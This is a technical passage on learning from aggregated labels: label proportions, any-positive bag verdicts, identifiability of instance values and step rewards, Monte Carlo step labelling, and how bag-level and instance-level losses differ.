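To compare verdicts with totals, we can construct a corrected label for verdicts like the one for proportions. Let Z be 1 for a negative bag and 0 for a positive one. A bag is negative only if the chosen instance and all the others are negative, so

E[Z | x] = (1 − η(x))(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

The corrected label 1 − Z/(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ therefore has an average of η(x). For p = 0.1 and k = 50, it equals 1 in every positive bag and about −174 in every negative bag, so the average depends on a few very large negative values.

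The table shows the variances of this label and the corrected label from a total, for independent instances with p = 0.1.

| Bag size k | Negative bags | Chance that a negative instance is in a positive bag | Variance with a verdict | Variance with a total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.61 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.86 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.994 | 156 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.99997 | 30,500 | 9 |

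When the bag label is a total, the variance is 0.09k for a bag of k instances, so it doubles when the bag size doubles. When the label is a verdict, the variance eventually grows about tenfold for every 22 instances added to the bag.

A better method could improve on this correction but could not avoid the exponential loss, because the verdicts contain so little information. A verdict carries one bit when half the bags are negative, but at most about 0.05 bits for k = 50 in the table and about 0.0004 bits for k = 100.

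This is consistent with Sabato and Tishby's logarithmic bound because that bound concerns errors on bags. When k = 50, a model that labels every instance positive is wrong about only 0.5% of bags, although it is wrong about 90% of instances. That model is good enough for a learner with an allowed bag error of 1%. Auer's algorithm returns a rectangle that covers everything if it estimates that the share of negative bags is below half the allowed error. It never has to learn from extremely rare negative bags, so the number of bags it needs grows only in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors.

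The exponential loss also depends on p staying the same as bags grow, because it is roughly determined by kp, the expected number of positives per bag. If bags contain one positive on average, p = 1/k, and a negative instance has about a 37% chance of being in a negative bag at any large bag size. Large bags can therefore be as informative as small ones if their positives are rarer.

### A pass-or-fail verdict on a long episode

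If a model writes 50-step solutions and has an independent 10% chance of getting each step wrong, about 52 out of 10,000 solutions will be right. Those solutions contain about 2,600 steps that the engineer knows to be right. For each of the other 9,948 solutions, the engineer knows only that at least one step is wrong. With a 2% error rate per step, about 3,600 solutions would be right, giving about 180,000 steps known to be right.

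An engineer learning about steps from verdicts should therefore avoid problems that the model nearly always fails. Problems that it nearly always solves are not much better, since they provide few wrong steps to learn from. Longer solutions are harmful mainly when they increase the expected number of errors.

These calculations assume independence, which is doubtful for solutions. Suppose a model checks its work only after it has made a mistake. The check is a sound step, but it appears only in solutions that also contain a wrong step. If those solutions all fail, a scorer trained on the verdicts cannot learn that the check is sound and may well penalise it. An agent trained with these scores could then learn to stop checking.

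On the cautious view, the engineer should use the verdicts to predict whether whole solutions are right, and should not assume that the step scores inside the predictor are accurate. Sabato and Tishby's guarantee supports predictions about whole solutions, as long as new solutions come from the same distribution as the old ones. It also covers cases where the "right if no step is wrong" rule sometimes fails, but the error is then only guaranteed to be close to the lowest that any model in the class can achieve.

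Sabato and Tishby take the cautious view but allow exceptions. They accept Blum and Kalai's theorem and object only that its assumption of independence is unrealistic in many applications. Their warning about instance rules doesn't cover every case, and they mention later work in which bags sometimes sped up learning about single instances.

Doran and Ray identify a wider set of such cases. Their bound requires every kind of negative instance to appear in negative bags at a rate of at least γ. The instances need not be independent, and different bags can contain quite different kinds of instance. In the example of the model that checks its work, γ is zero. If one check in 20 occurred in a solution without mistakes, and every other kind of sound step occurred in such solutions at least that often, γ would be 0.05. The scorer could then learn that checks are sound, but it would need about 20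 times as much data as it would with a correct label on every sampled step.

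## The view that the grouping decides what can be learned

Doran and Ray's γ depends on which instances share a bag, and collecting more bags of the same kind does not change it. The third view is that, for bag labels in general, the composition of the bags matters as much as their number.

The earlier example with two types of instance shows how much the grouping can matter. In one model, type A is positive with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4. In the other, the probabilities are swapped. For a typical random bag of 100, the two models' predictions differ by only 2 positives. For a bag of 100 that contains only type A, they predict 60 and 40 positives, a gap ten times as wide with the same noise. Evidence grows with the square of the gap when the noise is fixed, so one such bag is worth about 100 random bags, or 100 individual labels.

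### Bags whose members share features

*Learning from Aggregated Data* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) compares random bags with "curated" bags. An advertising platform forms curated bags by picking some features, such as age group and city, and putting everyone with the same combination of values into one bag.

If the model uses only those features, the learner loses nothing by seeing totals. Suppose the model computes a score z from the features and converts it into a probability h. Training changes each parameter β according to the slope of the loss. For the log loss, the slope for one instance is (h − y) × ∂z/∂β. When all k members of a bag have the same features, h and ∂z/∂β are the same for all of them, so the slopes add up to

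(kh − (y₁ + … + yₖ)) × ∂z/∂β.

The labels appear only as a total. If the model predicts 0.4 for each of four people and one of them converts, the bracket is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, regardless of which person converted. Every training step, and therefore the final model, is the same as it would be with individual labels. The argument also works for the square loss and for a common loss for counts, because in each of them the label interacts with the score only by multiplying it.

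People who share an age group and a city still differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues handle this with an additive model, whose score is a sum of parts, such as one for age and one for city. The slope for the age part depends on a person's other features only through h, which the learner can compute without labels. Bags grouped by age are therefore enough to train the age part, and bags grouped by city are enough for the city part. A part that combines age and city needs bags whose members share both.

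"No loss" therefore means no loss compared with the same additive model trained on individual labels. A network that combines dozens of features freely might be more accurate, but training it this way would need bags whose members have the same value for every feature, and many of those bags would contain only one person.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 41 million advertising records from Criteo, an advertising company. They formed bags from pairs of features and gave each pair its own small neural network. The test errors with individual and aggregate labels were identical, which confirms the algebra. Random bags gave higher errors throughout, and the errors rose with bag size. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the model for random bags was a single network that used all the features, and each person in the curated data contributed to several bag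 labels.

In Chen and colleagues' theory for random bags, the bound on the excess error also grows roughly in proportion to the bag size k when the number of bags is fixed. Bags ten times as large therefore need about a hundred times as many labels to keep the bound the same. As k approaches the size of the data set, the bound goes to infinity, because all the bags then contain nearly the same people. But this analysis assumes that each bag's label is a single yes or no, with the probability of "yes" equal to the bag's share of positives. Busa-Fekete and colleagues showed in 2025 that the number of bags need not grow with k when the labels are the proportions themselves and the loss is the square loss. The trade-off that Chen and colleagues found is therefore not an unavoidable result of random grouping.

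### Bags that overlap

Training the age and city parts separately puts each person in two bags. Such overlap gives the learner extra equations about the same hidden labels.

Suppose a young person and an old person visit a site on phones, another young person and old person visit on computers, and two of the four convert. Grouping by age gives one conversion among the young and one among the old, and grouping by device gives one on phones and one on computers. These totals would be the same whether the young phone user and the old computer user converted or the old phone user and the young computer user did. Another bag containing the young phone user and the old computer user would reveal all four labels, because its total would be 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

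Overlap between bags makes it easier to learn about instances, but it can defeat the purpose of aggregating data for privacy. *PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) therefore requires that bags not overlap and that each have at least k members.

### Grouping by predicted label

PriorBoost is a method for a learner who can choose the bags but never sees an individual label. It trains with an instance-level loss, which works well if the members of a bag have similar expected labels. Suppose four people have conversion probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing 0.9 with 0.1 and 0.8 with 0.2 gives two bags that each have an expected proportion of 0.5. Pairing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.1 gives expected proportions of 0.85 and 0.15, which are close to the individual probabilities.

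The learner doesn't know these probabilities at the start, so it estimates them in stages:

1. Split the data into equal slices.
2. Form random bags from the first slice, obtain their mean labels and train a model.
3. Use this model to predict the label of every instance in the next slice.
4. Sort the instances by prediction and cut the sorted list into bags of at least k, choosing the cuts that minimise the squared differences within bags.
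5. Obtain the mean labels of the new bags and train a new model on this slice alone.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the remaining slices.

Each round uses new instances, so the bags never overlap. The first model only has to sort the next slice better than chance.

Javanmard and colleagues prove that the error under this loss depends heavily on the grouping. In linear regression with random bags of size k, the squared error in the coefficients stays above roughly (1 − 1/k)² times the squared size of the true coefficients, or 81% for k = 10, however much data the learner has. If the learner could form bags by sorting instances by their true expected labels, the error would shrink to zero as the data grew.

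The experiments used about a million generated examples with eight features, split into 256 slices. For every bag size up to 64, PriorBoost reached the same test error as training on individual labels, while a single round of random bags did worse as the bags grew. A variant that kept the data from all earlier rounds learned more slowly and ended with a larger error, because the early, badly sorted bags stayed in its training set. The results for yes-or-no labels were similar. When the researchers added noise to the labels for privacy, the best bag size grew with the amount of data.

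These experiments favour PriorBoost in two ways. The data came from the same kind of model that the method fits, with little noise in the regression task. The comparison with random bags also used an uncorrected instance-level loss, whose bias the methods of Busa-Fekete and colleagues remove. The results show that regrouping reduces the harm from this bias, but not that it beats random bags with a corrected loss.

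Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues (2024) found in *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* that, for several losses, the best way to form bags is approximately to cluster the instances by their features or labels. This holds both for label proportions and when the bag label is the label of one undisclosed member.

### Pairs of bags with different proportions

A learner who cannot choose the bags may still be able to use differences between them. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, assume that positives have the same distribution of features in every bag, as do negatives, so only the proportion of positives changes from bag to bag. They call this a mutual contamination model because each bag is a sample of one class contaminated by the other.

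Suppose that 80% of the steps in one large bag are wrong, compared with 30% in another. Long steps make up 38% of the first bag and 28% of the second. If a share P of wrong steps are long, and a share N of right steps are, then

0.8P + 0.2N = 0.38 and 0.3P + 0.7N = 0.28.

The solution is P = 0.42 and N = 0.22, so the learner can work out how common long steps are in each class without a label on any step. The same calculation works for a model's average loss, so the learner can train on the two bags as if it had separate samples of right and wrong steps.

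Solving the equations requires dividing by the difference between the proportions, here 0.5. A smaller difference magnifies the noise, and a difference of zero leaves no solution. Scott and Zhang therefore pair the bags to maximize the sum of the squared differences, and weight each pair by its squared difference. A pair that differs by 0.5 gets 100 times the weight of a pair of the same size that differs by 0.05.

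When bags are small, their observed proportions can be in the wrong order. If two bags of eight come from sources with true proportions of 0.45 and 0.55, this happens 26% of the time. Scott and Zhang deal with this by merging the bags into two piles. They take the bags two at a time, add the one with the higher proportion to a "mostly positive" pile and the other to a "mostly negative" pile, and then compare the piles. As the number of bags grows, the learned classifier's error, averaged over the two classes, approaches the lowest possible, even if the bags stay small. *Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise* (2022) extends the method to C classes by using groups of C bags instead of pairs.

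Scott and Zhang point out that most experiments on label proportions shuffle a data set before dividing it into bags, so all the bags have the same expected proportion. They instead drew a different proportion for each bag. On census data with 8,192 people and proportions between 0 and 0.5, they measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative. Moving from 1,024 bags of eight to 16 bags of 512 lowered this chance from 0.873 to 0.867 for their method and from 0.872 to 0.726 for InvCal, an older method.

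They say the problem becomes intractable when the proportions are equal. This is too strong for random bags, whose observed proportions still differ by chance. Those differences shrink as bags grow, but the guarantees of Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that a learner can use them.

Bags that all have the same proportion of positives can be enough if the learner knows the shape of the data. In *PAC Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (2023), Brahmbhatt, Saket and Raghuveer consider instances from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with a flat boundary between the classes. In the simplest case, the distribution is a round cloud and the boundary passes through its centre. If every bag of ten has seven positives, the average instance lies on the positive side, and the line to it from the centre is at right angles to the boundary, so the learner can find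 the boundary by averaging. For Gaussian distributions in general, their method needs far more data, with a bound that grows with the eighth power of the bag size. When every bag is half positive, the learner can find the boundary but not which side is positive.

The assumption that each class looks the same in every bag is doubtful for solutions. Wrong steps may be arithmetic slips in easy problems and misused theorems in hard ones. Comparing easy with hard problems would then confuse the signs of an error with the signs of a hard problem.

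### Choosing the bag size to save labels

Grouping can also reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2010), in *Reducing Label Complexity by Learning From Bags*, consider a learner that tries to limit the number of labels it requests and can query whether a bag contains any positive instance. Laboratories use the same idea when they pool blood samples for testing.

If 1% of instances are positive, most labels on single instances are negative, and each label carries only about 0.08 bits on average. A bag of 69 is negative half the time, so its label carries a full bit, and a negative label shows that all 69 instances are negative. If 30% of instances are positive, a bag of just two is negative 49% of the time, so its label carries about one bit, but a label on a single instance already carries 0.88 bits, so grouping saves little.

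Sabato and colleagues show how to choose the bag size from the properties of the problem, and prove that considerably fewer labels are needed when the classes are uneven. They also give a simple iterative procedure that finds a linear classifier from such bags, which worked on synthetic and real data. Their result is consistent with the exponential loss described earlier, because that loss occurs only when bags are so large that nearly all are positive.

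### What a designer of episode feedback controls

An engineer cannot regroup the steps of finished solutions, but can influence which steps appear together before collecting the verdicts.

One choice is where episodes start and stop. If the engineer knows that the first six steps of a ten-step solution are right, new episodes can start at step seven, so each verdict covers four unknown steps instead of ten. If each step independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 66% of these episodes pass, compared with 35% of full solutions. Stopping early also makes the bags smaller, but it requires something to check at the stopping point, such as a known intermediate result or a reward for that segment.

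The engineer can also choose the policy that generates the episodes. If a model checks its work only after making a mistake, as in the earlier example, the engineer could instruct it to check a random half of its solutions as well. Suppose that 60% of solutions have no mistakes and pass, the other 40% fail, and no solution contains more than one check. Then 30% of all solutions would pass and contain a check, and 40% would fail and contain one. About 43% of checks would be in correct solutions, so γ for checks would rise from zero to 0.43.

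Using several models of different strengths would vary the proportion of wrong steps, as Scott and Zhang's method requires. But the models might also make different kinds of mistakes, which would violate the method's main assumption.

### Continuations that share a prefix

The engineer can also generate several episodes with the same opening. Monte Carlo step labelling does this to estimate the value of a step by random sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used it to label the steps of mathematics solutions without human markers. For each step, a language model called the completer starts from the prefix ending in that step and writes several continuations, or rollouts. A program compares their final answers with the known answer. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

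This is a form of grouping by shared features. All the continuations in a group have the same prefix, so their average outcome estimates the chance of success from that prefix, just as the average label in a curated bag estimates the probability of a positive label for people with those features. The episodes also overlap, because they share the steps in the prefix.

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed from the prefix just before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed from the prefix that includes it. The soft labels are 0.75 and 0.25, so the step appears to lower the chance of success by 0.5. This drop is relative to the completer's typical next step at that point, because the continuations from the earlier prefix include whatever next steps the completer tends to write. The hard label is 1 for both prefixes, so it shows no change.

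The comparison separates the effect of a bad step from the effect of a hard problem. A theorem that tends to come up in hard problems looks bad when a learner compares different solutions. Here, both groups of continuations start from the same problem and the same earlier steps, so the problem's difficulty affects both.

With eight continuations from each prefix, the estimated drop of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22. If the step made no difference, and eight of the sixteen continuations succeeded, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 13% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 150 continuations from each prefix.

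Most of the computation goes into generating text, since checking the answers is automatic. A ten-step solution has nine unfinished prefixes, so eight continuations from each means 72 rollouts. If every rollout also ends at step ten, the completer writes 360 steps to label one ten-step solution. With 150 continuations from each prefix, it would write 6,750 steps. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step for a training set of about 440,000 solutions. They acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computing but say it still costs much less than human marking.

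To test the labels, they marked 160 steps by hand. With four continuations from their largest completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations because of false positives. If a prefix contains an error but still has a 10% chance of leading to the right answer, at least one continuation succeeds 34% of the time with four attempts and 81% with sixteen. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones with more continuations, though models trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well.

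More continuations make the soft label a better estimate of the chance of success, which is not the same as correctness. A wrong step can have a high chance of success if the completer usually corrects the mistake, and a correct step can have a low chance if it begins a valid method that the completer cannot finish. The second case could explain the drop from 6 of 8 to 2 of 8. The label also depends on the completer, so changing the completer can change a step's label even though the step is no more or less correct. Larger completers produced labels closer to the human ones, and a completer whose training data left out the test questions did markedly worse.

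## When bag labels determine instance values

More continuations make a step's soft label less noisy, but no amount of data can determine an instance value if the bag labels are consistent with more than one. The three views first differ on this question of identifiability. The guarantees of Busa-Fekete and colleagues apply to random bags, whose labels determine the instance probabilities, while Sabato and Tishby point to bags whose labels do not. On the third view, whether the labels determine instance values depends on how the instances are grouped. For simple aggregation rules, we can write down the condition under which they do.

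### Totals as equations

Suppose there are finitely many types of instance, and every instance of a type has the same value, such as a step reward or a probability of being positive. Make a table with a column for each type and a row for each bag, and enter the number of instances of each type in each bag. This table is the count matrix C. Multiplying it by the list of instance values v gives the list of bag totals t:

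Cv = t.

If the values are probabilities, t holds the average totals over many bags with the same composition.

Two lists of values, v and w, give the same totals exactly when C(v − w) = 0. If C has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, this happens only when v = w, so the totals determine every value. Otherwise, some non-zero list u satisfies Cu = 0, and adding u to the true values changes no total.

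Suppose types A and B have values a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. If every bag is {A, B}, the learner has only the equation a + b = 1, which a = 0 and b = 1 also satisfy. Adding bags of the form {A, A, B} gives a second equation, 2a + b = 1.6. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a = 0.6, so b = 0.4. Adding bags of the form {A, A, B, B} instead would not help, because their total is always twice that of {A, B}.

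The condition assumes that the values could be any numbers. If the values are known to lie within certain limits, the bag totals can determine more of them. For example, if a and b are probabilities and the total for {A, B} is 2, both must be 1.

Full rank also doesn't guarantee a good estimate from limited data. Suppose some bags contain 50 of each type and others contain 51 of A and 49 of B, so their totals differ by a − b. If the true difference is 0.2 and the learner estimates each average total with a standard error of 0.1, its estimate of a − b has a standard error of 0.14, about 70% of the true difference.

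Random bags satisfy the rank condition because their composition varies. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, prove a version for instances described by any features, without a fixed list of types. They assume that the instances in a bag are independent and that the learner sees the mean of their values. Let Δ(x) be the difference between a model's prediction and the true average value for instances with description x. A wrong model can match the bag means only if its errors cancel in practically every bag. But for k independent instances, the average square of the summed errors is

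k E[Δ²] + k(k − 1)(E[Δ])²,

where E stands for the average over instances. Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if Δ is zero for practically every instance. In bags that are always {A, B}, an error of 0.4 on A and −0.4 on B cancels every time. If A and B are equally common and the learner draws pairs independently, half the pairs are {A, A} or {B, B}, and the errors show.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on six benchmark data sets, using the means of random groups of four. A tree-based model's mean squared error was 1% to 28% higher than with individual labels. They warn that their theory may not hold when people collect data group by group, since members of a group then tend to be alike.

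### Step rewards that give the same returns

Episodes fail the rank condition if a step's value can depend on its position. Suppose every episode has ten steps. Adding 1 to every first step's reward and subtracting 1 from every second step's reward changes no return, because each episode has one of each.

The same thing happens with more general changes. Let s be the state before a step and s′ the state after it. In a written solution, the state can be the prefix. Suppose Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, and we add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over an episode, the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so the total change is the potential of the final state minus that of the first. If Φ is zero at the start and end of every episode, no return changes. If Φ has one fixed value at every start and another at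 every end, all returns shift by the same constant. This technique is called potential-based reward shaping. Moving a constant between time steps is the special case in which Φ depends only on the number of steps taken.

Suppose a wrong step has a reward of −1 and a right step has a reward of 0. Two solutions share a right first step, but the second step of one is wrong. Setting Φ to −1 after the shared first step and to 0 everywhere else gives the following rewards.

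| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution, true rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong solution, true rewards | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Right solution, changed rewards | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong solution, changed rewards | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The changed rewards penalize the correct first step for the wrong solution and give no penalty for the mistake at step two. A learner given only returns cannot determine which set of rewards is true.

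An agent that maximises the return can use either set of rewards. Each episode has the same return under both, so each policy has the same expected return and the ranking of policies does not change. The difference in value between two actions in the same state also stays the same. At step two, the remaining total is 0 for the right step and −1 for the wrong one. With the changed rewards, these totals are 1 and 0, so the right step is still better by 1. The learned policy can therefore be right even when the step values are wrong. However, someone who uses the step values to find the mistake in a solution would look at step one. An agent that picks each step for its immediate reward could also go wrong, because the change in potential can differ from one step to another.

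When the learner knows the return of every possible episode, potentials account for all the remaining ambiguity in the step rewards. Suppose two sets of step rewards give the same return for every episode, and let d be the difference between them at each step. Then d sums to zero over any whole episode. Any two ways of finishing from a state s can follow the same opening, so d must have the same sum over both finishes. Let Φ(s) be the negative of that sum. The difference at a step from s to s′ is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and Φ is zero at the start and end of every episode.

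For example, suppose an agent chooses between two options at each of three steps, and a step's reward can depend on everything before it. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 step rewards but eight possible episodes, so the returns leave six quantities undetermined. These are the potentials of the prefixes of one or two steps.

Including the history in the description x makes the step values meaningful when steps depend on one another, but it also adds potentials that returns cannot determine. If the learner instead assumes that a kind of step is worth the same wherever it occurs, the count matrix may have full column rank, which makes the values identifiable. Those values will be misleading if the assumption is false.

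Training data also contain only some of the possible episodes, so further changes to the step values can fit the data and still harm the policy. Suppose every episode in the data consists of one step of type A and one of type B, worth 0.6 and 0.4. A learner could fit the returns perfectly by giving A the value 0 and B the value 1. An agent using these values would take step B twice, for a predicted return of 2 but an actual return of 0.8, which is less than the return of 1 in the data.

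### When verdicts show which steps are wrong

Verdicts need a different condition, because the any-positive rule does not add up the instance labels. As in the example of forks and spoons, verdicts cannot show that an instance is negative if it appears only in positive bags. But if we assume that every kind of negative instance sometimes appears in a negative bag, we can conclude that instances found only in positive bags are positive.

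In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) quantify this condition for step scoring. Their instances are prefixes, and a prefix is positive if it contains an error. They require a fixed number M such that, for any set of negative instances that occurs at all, the probability of a positive bag containing one of them is at most M times the probability of a negative bag containing one. With M = 9, a correct prefix can appear in up to nine wrong solutions for every right one.

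Their theorem concerns a loss that compares the verdict with a weighted average of the scores in a bag, where higher scores get more weight. The temperature, α, controls the weighting, and the average approaches the maximum score as α approaches zero. If the M-condition holds and bag size is bounded, then for some small enough α the true instance labels are the only scores with the lowest expected loss, except for scores that differ from them only on a set of instances with probability zero. Jia and colleagues also prove that if a sequence of scorers approaches the lowest loss, their scores converge to the true labels.

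The proof corrects a faulty scorer in two stages:

1. If a wrong prefix has a score below 1, raise it to 1. This raises the combined score of every solution that contains the prefix. All of these solutions are wrong, so the loss falls.
2. If a correct prefix has a score above 0, lower it to 0. This reduces the loss on right solutions. It may increase the loss on wrong ones, but only slightly when α is small, because the prefixes that really are wrong already bring the combined score close to 1. There are at most M wrong solutions of this kind for each right one, so a small enough α makes the gain larger than the cost.

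How small α has to be depends on M. For solutions with ten prefixes, the inequalities in the proof allow α up to about 0.10 when M = 9, but only about 0.014 when M = 199.

A small α makes the true labels unique by only a narrow margin. Consider a scorer that identifies a wrong solution once it is complete but gives all nine earlier prefixes a score of 0. It predicts every verdict correctly, so the verdicts alone do not rule it out. At α = 0.1, its loss on a wrong solution is about 0.0004, compared with almost zero for the true labels and 0.69 for a coin flip. Training would therefore reduce the loss very little by moving from this scorer to the true labels. A larger α widens the margin, but the proof requires α to be below one half, and Jia and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiments.

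### What the condition means for hard problems

For a single correct prefix, the M-condition requires at least one in every 1 + M solutions containing it to be right. So when the model that wrote the training solutions continues from any correct prefix, it must reach a right answer with probability at least 1/(1 + M). The correct prefix with the lowest such probability in the data set determines M.

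Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, although its first step is correct 90% of the time. After a correct first step, it succeeds on average 0.001/0.9, or about 0.11%, of the time, so M must be at least 899. At that rate, an engineer would need about 2,700 attempts beginning with a particular correct step for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

If the model never solves the problem, no value of M is large enough. Its correct prefixes appear only in wrong solutions, so the loss is lowest when the scorer marks them all as wrong. A neural network tends to give similar prefixes similar scores, so it might learn from solved problems that some of these steps are sound, but it might also carry the mistaken scores over to solved problems. The theorem does not show which will happen, because it assumes that each prefix's score can vary independently.

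The condition can fail even when the overall success rate is high. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 80% of its attempts, but sometimes begins a valid geometric proof that it never finishes. The first geometric step is correct but never leads to a correct solution, so the verdicts cannot distinguish it from a mistake. A stronger model could fix this by finishing some of these proofs, because the condition depends on how the solutions in the data turn out.

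The condition is therefore hardest to meet on problems at the edge of the model's ability, where an engineer might most want to know which step went wrong.

### Bags as distributions

*Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2014) had already introduced the minimum rate γ at which negative instances must come from negative bags. It treats a bag as a probability distribution over instances, from which the learner sees a sample. For example, a drug molecule shifts continuously between shapes and spends more time in some than in others, so any finite list of its shapes is only a sample.

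For example, suppose that half of all bags contain only negatives, and that the share of positives in the other half varies evenly between 20% and 100%, averaging 60%. Negative instances then make up 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of all instances. Negative bags supply 50 of those 70 percentage points, so γ is 5/7, or about 0.71. For prefixes of solutions of equal length, the two conditions are the same, with γ = 1/(1 + M). In Sabato and Tishby's counterexample, γ is zero because there are no negative bags.

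Doran and Ray's model tolerates one kind of labeling error, in which a bag labeled positive contains no positive instances. This happens, for example, when a mistake in the answer key makes a sound solution count as wrong. Such errors only make negative instances appear in positive bags more often, so the guarantee for instances still holds as long as γ stays above zero. For predicting bag labels, however, Doran and Ray require every positive bag to contain at least some minimum share of positive instances.

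Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite fault breaks the any-positive rule, because a right answer reached through flawed reasoning puts a positive instance in a negative bag. For example, a model might still reach the right answer 10% of the time from a wrong prefix on an easy problem, but only 0.1% of the time from a correct prefix on a hard one. The verdicts would then make the wrong prefix look sounder than the correct one.

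If the rule holds, the learner can rank instances without knowing γ. Let c(x) be the chance that a bag is positive given that the learner drew instance x from it. c(x) is 1 for every positive instance and at most 1 − γ for every negative one, so a good estimate of c(x) ranks positives above negatives. Choosing a cut-off between them requires some knowledge of γ. Ranking is also hard when γ is small. With γ = 1/900, some correct prefixes have a c(x) of 0.9989, compared with 1 for wrong prefixes, and the general bound that Doran and Ray prove for ranking grows as 1/γ⁴.

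### Labels that compare instances

Some labels compare instances instead of combining their values. For these, Zhang and colleagues treat models as equivalent if they predict the labels equally well. They prove that under mild conditions maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, converges to the set of models equivalent to the true one. They call this consistency up to an equivalence relation.

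Suppose each label shows only which of two instances has the higher value, and each value is a prediction plus normally distributed noise with the same known spread. The chance that the first instance has the higher value depends on the difference between the two predictions. If the first is higher 76% of the time, its prediction is higher by one standard deviation of the noise. Comparisons determine every difference but not the overall level, because adding 5 to every value would not change any comparison. A few individual labels would supply the missing constant. On the same six data sets, the error from comparisons, after correcting for this constant, was 6% to 120% higher than the error from individual labels.

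Other labels record whether two instances belong to the same class. The learner can use them to group instances but not to name the groups, so at best it recovers the classes up to a relabelling. The same limit applies to labels on three instances that record whether the first is more similar to the second than to the third. Zhang and colleagues show that these three-instance labels can leave the class probabilities ambiguous even after allowing for relabelling. If similarity means belonging to the same class, and the model gives every instance the same probabilities for three classes, the labels have the same distribution whether those probabilities are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 or 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

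The table sets out the conditions for each kind of label, assuming unlimited data.

| Aggregation rule | Condition | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean, with finitely many types | The count matrix has full column rank | Nothing |
| Sum or mean, with finitely many types | The count matrix lacks full column rank | Any change u to the values with Cu = 0 |
| Mean, with any features | The instances in a bag are independent | Nothing |
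| Sum of step rewards that can depend on the state | The learner knows the return of every possible episode | A potential difference at each step |
| Any-positive | The learner knows that every negative instance appears in negative bags at a rate of at least γ > 0 | Nothing |
| Any-positive | Some negative instances appear only in positive bags | Whether those instances are positive or negative |
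| Which of two values is higher | The noise is normal, with the same known spread for all instances | One constant added to every value |
| Whether two instances share a class | The instances are independent | At least the names of the classes |

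## Fitting the bag total or fitting each instance to it

Even when bag labels determine the instance values, what a model learns depends on how the loss compares its predictions with those labels. The bag-level loss, which is the proportion matching that Yu and colleagues analysed, fits only the average prediction for a bag to the bag's label. The instance-level loss fits every prediction in the bag to that label. The two losses can lead to very different predictions, even with the same random bags and unlimited data.

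### The penalty inside the instance-level loss

Suppose two of the four instances in a bag are positive, and a model predicts 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The average prediction is 0.4, so the bag-level square loss is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. The instance-level loss is the average squared difference between each prediction and 0.5, which is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.10. The difference between the two losses, 0.09, is the variance of the four predictions.

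Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, prove that this holds for every bag:

instance-level loss = bag-level loss + variance of the predictions within the bag.

To see why, we can split the gap between the label and one prediction into two parts: from the label to the average prediction, and from the average to that prediction. When we square the sum of these parts and average over the predictions, the cross terms cancel because deviations from an average add to zero.

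The variance term does not involve the labels, so it pulls the predictions in a bag towards one another whether the bag has many positives or none. It therefore acts as a regularizer, a term that makes a model less sensitive to noise but adds some bias. For other convex losses, the instance-level loss is still at least as large as the bag-level loss. If the loss has bounded curvature, the difference is at most a constant times the variance.

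Javanmard and colleagues also propose an interpolating loss, which multiplies the variance term by a number ρ between 0 and 1. Setting ρ to 0 gives the bag-level loss, and setting it to 1 gives the instance-level loss.

### What each loss learns from random bags

With the instance-level loss, the best prediction for an instance is the average label of the bags that contain it. In random bags this average is

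p + (η(x) − p)/k.

With p = 0.3 and k = 10, an instance with η = 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.36, as in the earlier example. All predictions lie between 0.27 and 0.37, so a cut-off of 0.5 would label every instance negative. But the predictions are still in the right order, and a cut-off of 0.32 would separate instances with η above one half from the rest.

An engineer can undo the shrinkage after training by multiplying each prediction's distance from p by k, though this also multiplies any errors. The corrected label of Busa-Fekete and colleagues makes a similar adjustment before training.

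Larger bags also make the order harder to learn. If two rare kinds of instance have η = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the learner needs about 56 bags of ten containing each kind for the expected difference between their average bag labels to be three standard errors. With bags of 100, it needs about 590.

For the bag-level loss, *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* gives the expected value over random bags:

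(1/k) × (instance square loss) + ((k − 1)/k) × (average prediction − p)².

The instance square loss here is the loss on true individual labels. The formula comes from squaring the sum of k independent errors, as in the earlier argument that random bags determine instance values. If the model class contains η, then η minimizes both terms, so the learner eventually predicts 0.9 where η is 0.9.

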